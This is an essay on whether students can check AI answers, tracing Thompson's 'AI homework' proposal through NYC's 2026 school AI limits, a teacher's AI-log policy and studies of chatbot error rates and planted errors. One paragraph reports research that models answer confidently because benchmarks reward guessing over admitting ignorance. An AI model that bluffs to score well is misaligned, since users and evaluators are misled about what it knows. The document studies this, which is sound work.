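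High school students get two 45-minute lessons a year on AI. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists the topics as how AI works, data privacy and bias, and appropriate uses in school. Checking an AI's statement against a source isn't on the list, though a teacher could fit it in. Up to 50,000 students, about 5 percent of the system, may also join one of five pilot programmes. One of these, Playlab, resembles Thompson's idea in that students work with an application built for a particular assignment and examine AI outputs for bias and reasoning. They may do this for no more than two assignments per marking period, and since each student can join only one pilot, few will use Playlab.

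The pilots rule out AI homework, since a trained teacher must directly supervise all use, and the rules for the mathematics tool, Edia, specify "never homework". Supervision, unlike Thompson's software, makes it hard for students to consult another chatbot unseen. But students can still use AI unsupervised at home, where the city has no control. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, made this point about both cities and argued that AI literacy may matter more than restriction. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, that children from richer families would learn to use AI anyway and poorer ones would fall behind. He called the policy a "knee-jerk reaction", much as Banks had described the 2023 block.

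Other critics thought the city had done too little. Kelly Clancy, leader of a parents' group, complained that the pilots made high school students "guinea pigs for big tech". Officials also lack a good baseline for judging the results. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026), they admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools were using and hadn't named the 38 programs whose AI features they were disabling.

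Thompson's essay gives reason to doubt the moratorium, since a 13-year-old who uses ChatGPT at home will get no practice at school in catching its mistakes. The city's best defence is that she must first learn enough to check its answers. Samuels wants schools to be places where students "think, read, write, reason" and work through difficulty, and warns that generative AI makes it easier to skip this. Teaching basic skills first and introducing supervised AI later is a sensible order for Thompson's exercise too, but two lessons a year and a small pilot offer little supervised practice. An advisory coalition is due to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

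National politics gives schools little guidance. Klein reports that Donald Trump signed an order in 2025 calling for AI throughout school education, while his Surgeon General's office advised schools in May 2026 to limit screen time. Seven states, some Republican and some Democratic, passed laws in 2026 on school devices and digital tools. Utah's law forbids schools from using AI to grade students' work.

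### A teacher who required AI logs

Joseph Reagle, who teaches at Northeastern University, tried something close to the record-keeping in Thompson's proposal. He let students use AI but made them document it, share their chatbot conversations, and link to their draft histories. He described the results in *Student AI use* at the end of the 2025–26 academic year.

Some students pasted in AI text and fell for a trap Reagle had set. Others disguised the copying by typing the text by hand or using a plugin that imitates human typing. In less clear-cut cases, students had AI supply the thesis, sources, summaries and outline, then wrote the prose themselves. Reagle found this "definitely concerning", and it shows a limit of Thompson's advice, because these students did write but had handed over most of the thinking. The skilful students brought their own ideas to the chatbot and asked it to help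 develop them, find and explain sources, or criticise a draft. Reagle's list of good uses doesn't include independently checking the chatbot's statements, which Thompson considered the main skill.

Reagle gave no numbers, so his account isn't evidence of how common each kind of use was, but it does show that a teacher can use logs to learn a good deal about how students work. He doubted that this would last, because he expected that students would be able to have AI agents, programs that carry out a whole task on a computer, research and write an essay at a human pace with human-looking mistakes. The draft history would then look genuine. Thompson's recording software would have the same weakness if an agent could operate it for the student.

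In response, Reagle planned to give less weight to writing done outside class and to add short surprise quizzes. He also planned exercises in using AI well, such as having it create a self-test. He feared that AI would weaken many students and widen the gap between them and the few who use it well. He expected those few to include people who had spent much of their childhood away from screens. If that guess is right, New York's limits for younger children could help produce the careful older students Thompson wanted.

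## Whether students can check AI answers, 2023 to 2026

The homework Thompson proposed depends on software that makes mistakes and students who can find them. Less than four months after *AI Homework*, OpenAI had a remedy for mistakes like the wrong sum he had got from ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Gets a Computer*, published on Stratechery in March 2023, Thompson asked "what about homework?" and showed three questions that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had answered incorrectly. The examples came from Stephen Wolfram, whose company runs Wolfram|Alpha, a service that computes answers to mathematical and factual questions.

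In January 2023, Wolfram asked ChatGPT for 3 to the power 73 and got an essay-style answer with the wrong number in it (Wolfram, 2023, *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*). He also asked a harder question, about the circumference of an ellipse, and was "inclined to believe" the answer until Wolfram|Alpha gave a different one. Wolfram has spent his career on mathematical software, and a student has little chance of spotting by reading a mistake that he missed.

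The remedy was tool use, in which a language model calls other software while it answers. The model writes a request, the software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model continues its answer. To find 3 to the power 73, the model only has to send the right expression to a program that calculates the result by fixed rules. With a Wolfram|Alpha plug-in, ChatGPT answered all three questions correctly, though one about Mercury took several exchanges between the two programs. OpenAI has since replaced plug-ins with custom versions of ChatGPT, according to a note on Wolfram's *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (2023).

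Some errors also come from the tools an AI uses. When Thompson asked about Tesla's finances, ChatGPT no longer invented a revenue figure, but the data it got from Wolfram|Alpha was out of date. A student who checked the answer on Wolfram|Alpha would have found the same old number and thought the answer was correct. To verify such a claim, a student needs a source other than the one the AI used.

### Fewer errors, in less obvious places

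Errors in school mathematics fell quickly even without tools. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported on a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari, who had ChatGPT answer each question several times and kept the most common answer. This cut its error rate from 47 to 2 percent in intermediate algebra, but only from 29 to 13 percent in statistics. ChatGPT presumably repeated the remaining mistakes from one answer to the next.

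By 2025 a model built for teaching did much better. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, in British classrooms, with human tutors supervising what it wrote. The tutors found factual errors in 5 of its 3,617 draft messages, about one in 720. These were short messages about school mathematics, so the rate is little guide to how often a model makes errors in essays on Hobbes.

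A low average error rate can also hide a question that a model nearly always gets wrong. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) gave three models a set of physics questions 30 times each. On one question, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97 percent of its attempts, which the researchers blamed on a quirk in the question's translation. Most students could have caught this mistake, since 87 percent of first-year physics students answer the question correctly.

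Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that models keep making confident mistakes partly because developers reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 minus 0.8, or −0.6, and the model would score better by declining to answer. A model that always answers will still have to guess at some arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, because they hardly appear in its training text and can't be worked out from the rest of it.

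In *Agents Over Bubbles*, Thompson (2026) writes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, hallucinate less, and that agents use loops to verify the work. In 2022, he had expected students to do the verifying. If software now does the first check, students have to find the errors it missed.

Checking an answer can also miss what the answer leaves out. In Stratechery's *Deep Research and Knowledge Value* (2025), Thompson described asking OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, about a friend's industry. The report answered all his questions but omitted one of the industry's major companies, which was privately held and barely had a web page. Thompson noticed only because his friend worked in the industry, and he wrote that other readers would get "the illusion of knowledge". A student could check every sentence of such a report,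 find them all true, and still misunderstand the subject.

Students see this difficulty too. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) notes that they can easily check whether a cited reference exists, but need to know the subject to spot flawed reasoning, and must also ask whether the answer is complete. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found both obvious and hard-to-notice errors in AI feedback on statistics exams. In a question about dog and cat owners, the model invented birds and fish, which a student would notice. In six other cases, it discussed two measures of correlation without mentioning that one, Spearman's, also suits ranked data. A student who didn't already know this would have no reason to look it up.

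### How many checks it takes to find one error

Suppose an AI answer contains 100 claims, and a student checks all of them against good sources without making a mistake, spending two minutes on each. If 20 are false, she finds one error for every five checks, or ten minutes of work. If only one is false, she finds one error in 100 checks, which take three hours and twenty minutes. She might come across that error early, but she would have to keep checking because she wouldn't know it was the only one.

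A student's own mistakes also matter more when the text has fewer errors. Suppose she checks 100 claims, catches every error, and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the true claims. If 20 claims are false, she rejects those 20 and four true ones. If only one is false, she rejects it and about five true ones, so she would make the answer worse more often than she improved it.

Planted errors matter more as models improve. Suppose an AI answer makes about 100 claims and only one is false. If the school's software replaces ten of the true claims with false ones, a student will find an error about every nine checks. This gives her practice that a good model would no longer provide, and gives her teacher something to mark. But she may learn to expect errors that often and stop checking too early when she uses a better system outside school. There she would do better to check thoroughly the few claims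 her argument depends on.

### How often learners notice

This arithmetic assumes that the student recognises every error she checks. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested what happens when learners decide for themselves what to check. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed specific factual errors into some of its answers. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems with the chatbot, an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a problem using a button under every answer, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

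On average, learners had about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent in a group whose chatbot made none. Some learners may have spotted mistakes without reporting them, but the practice scores suggest that many believed what they read. The study was quasi-experimental, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though the gap in scores is very large.

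A student who catches 15 percent of errors would read about 33 claims for each error she caught if 20 of the 100 claims above were false, and about 667 if one was.

Many participants checked an answer only if it clashed with what they already believed, which doesn't help someone who knows little or has the wrong idea. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted it less caught more errors, which partly supports the "zero trust" in Thompson's name for his homework. When the chatbot was wrong, performance on the problems fell more among participants who knew less about statistics. Tiffany Li suggested keeping such chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and using them later in the course. This fits the earlier objection that beginners know too little to check the answers.

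Changing the chatbot helped only partly. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), by the same team, found that shorter answers made logical errors easier to detect but didn't lead people to consult other sources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty persuaded fewer people of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed, and a warning on every answer doesn't help people identify which ones to check.

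Telling people where a model tends to fail also has uneven effects. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), participants learned about patterns of failure, such as errors on questions involving calculation, and then predicted which questions a model would get wrong. They expected it to get 10 high-school statistics questions right, down from 16 before, but their expectations about computer science didn't change.

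A learner can also notice a failure but misjudge its cause. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a task that the researchers designed to make GPT-3.5 fail. One student received several wrong answers and then a reply that the exercise was impossible, and closed the session.

### Students who know that something is wrong

In Thompson's scenario, students would know that the software is often wrong. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, report on exam questions at Georgia Tech that created a similar situation. They gave students in a power engineering course, mostly final-year undergraduates, an incorrect ChatGPT solution and asked them to find, explain and correct its errors.

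The autumn 2023 solution, from GPT-4, contained nearly a dozen significant errors, many of them obvious, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. The spring 2025 solution, from the early reasoning model o1, contained three errors. Only 11 of 30 students found all three, and seven found none.

The main error in 2025 shows why. The task was to design a circuit that keeps a source's reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work, as close to zero as possible while the load's demand varies from -36 to 60 units. The designer chooses two components and decides when to switch one of them on. ChatGPT made the reactive power exactly zero at the two ends of the range, which left a mismatch of 48 in the middle. Making it zero a quarter and three quarters of the way along, at -12 and 36, halves the worst mismatch to 24. Most of ChatGPT's calculations were correct,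 so a student who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the mistake. One student solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to proceed.

In 2023, most of the class could find the errors, but 18 of 28 students still failed to give a fully correct solution. The classes in the two years were small and worked on different problems, so their results don't show exactly how much harder checking had become. At the end of the 2025 term, OpenAI released o3, which got both circuits essentially right. A teacher who wanted to set these questions again with a current model would have to add errors deliberately.

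In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues planted bugs in AI-written code in a study with 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in words and a model wrote the code. If the code passed hidden tests, the platform had the model add a small bug, such as counting each item twice, and confirmed that the new version ran but failed the tests. If the original code failed, the student got it unchanged. The instructors warned everyone that the model was likely to make mistakes, but the platform didn't reveal which bugs were planted.

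Students who edited the code by hand fixed the first planted bug 92 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for bugs the model had made. The planted bugs were easier partly by design, since the platform added them only to code that already worked. Students typically changed about four characters to fix one. The results are encouraging about repair, but they don't measure whether students would notice a bug on their own, because students could run hidden tests to see that the code had failed, which they couldn't do with an essay on Hobbes.

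When reminded that the bugs were deliberate, one student wrote "I had my suspicions", then speculated that language models in general learn to be wrong on purpose because errors keep users sending prompts. Planted errors can therefore make students more careful but also give them a false idea of why AI fails. Teachers would need to explain afterwards how planted errors differ from AI's usual ones.

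Planted errors can also be too discouraging. Balakrishnan, Kway and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Perfect Assistant*, gave 907 students at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore an AI programming partner with several modes. In one, the AI wrote subtly flawed code and the student had to accept or reject it. Pass rates in that mode ranged from 39 to 78 percent across four lab sessions, compared with 76.5 to 91.5 percent in an ordinary chat mode, although the problems differed in difficulty. Across the course, 62 percent of students succeeded less than 30 percent of the time. The team also couldn't always tell a planted flaw from an unintended error by the model. The Auckland platform avoided this by testing each bug before a student saw it, but a history teacher would have to check each planted error herself.

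### Younger students and online sources

All of these participants were adults or university students, but Thompson wanted the homework for schools. His belief that young people were already learning to verify things for themselves rested largely on 16 interviews. A much larger test, published in 2021 by Joel Breakstone and colleagues at Stanford, had less hopeful results. In it, 3,446 American high school students judged online material with a live internet connection. One item was an anonymous video that claimed to show ballot stuffing in the 2016 Democratic primaries. A quick search would have shown that it was filmed in Russia, but only three students found where it came from, and just over half called it strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. The test predates ChatGPT, and students may have improved since, but unlike the interviews it measured what students did.

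Children may also mean something different by trust. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because they thought a chatbot should do what its maker built it to do. Older students more often linked trust to openness about limits, though the older groups were small, with 24 students aged 10 to 13 and 15 aged 14 to 18. By the younger children's standard, Thompson's error-planting software would be trustworthy, so a teacher would have to explain that software can work as intended and still give false answers.

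### Checking an answer and learning the subject

The best-known school trial measured how much students learned, not whether they could catch AI errors, and a student can do either without the other. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey mathematics practice with ordinary ChatGPT, with a version that behaved like a tutor, or with no AI. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 percent more of the practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17 percent worse than them on a later test that no one could use AI for. KQED reports that students with the tutor version did no better on the test than those who had practised without AI.

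According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, the chatbot solved only half the problems correctly, and its method was wrong 42 percent of the time. The researchers found that students often just asked it for the answer. This is a fair warning against giving students a fallible chatbot and expecting them to check it unprompted, but the study didn't test Thompson's homework, in which checking is the assignment.

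Other trials found gains. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, includes one in which 125 medical students at Jinan University in China revised orthopaedics for a week with either ChatGPT or ordinary internet sources. The ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI, roughly enough to move an average student to the 66th percentile. In another, 187 dental students at Wuhan University practised with instructional videos, and those who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a practical test. These students already had training in their field, and neither test measured whether they could catch a chatbot's errors.

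In the British LearnLM trial, people who knew the subject, rather than the students, checked the AI's answers. Students who got a problem wrong received either a written hint or a live session with a human tutor or the supervised AI. Of those given the hint, 65 percent solved the problem on the second attempt, compared with 91 percent of those who talked to a human tutor. The supervised AI did as well as the human tutors.

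*A Workshop Series for Effective Use of AI in Uncertain Times* (2026) reports a local survey in which 71 percent of introductory physics undergraduates used AI at least sometimes to check their homework before handing it in. They generally didn't consider this cheating. Using AI this way at least requires students to attempt the work themselves first, which Thompson's assignment does not. But if the AI marks a correct answer as incorrect, a student who can't verify its feedback may replace that answer with a wrong one.

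The experiments with planted errors do not show whether correcting AI answers teaches a subject better than ordinary homework does. Pădurean and colleagues recommend testing students before and after such exercises, and Balakrishnan and colleagues caution that their results describe engagement, not learning. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), on a course redesigned around criticising AI output, argues that students learn more by revising solutions than by passively receiving feedback. That is plausible, but in Thompson's case the alternative to correcting AI answers is writing the essay, which isn't passive.

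Thompson has become more worried about what people lose when AI does the research. In *Deep Research and Knowledge Value* he explained that he had never hired a researcher because "there is so much you learn on the way to a destination". He could easily judge the software's report on Apple's earnings because he had covered the company for nearly twelve years, and the better version of the report relied on ideas he had supplied. He then asked about people without that background: "What will be lost for the next generation of analysts?" He didn't connect the question to his homework proposal, but it also applies to a student who receives a finished answer about Hobbes before reading any of *Leviathan*.
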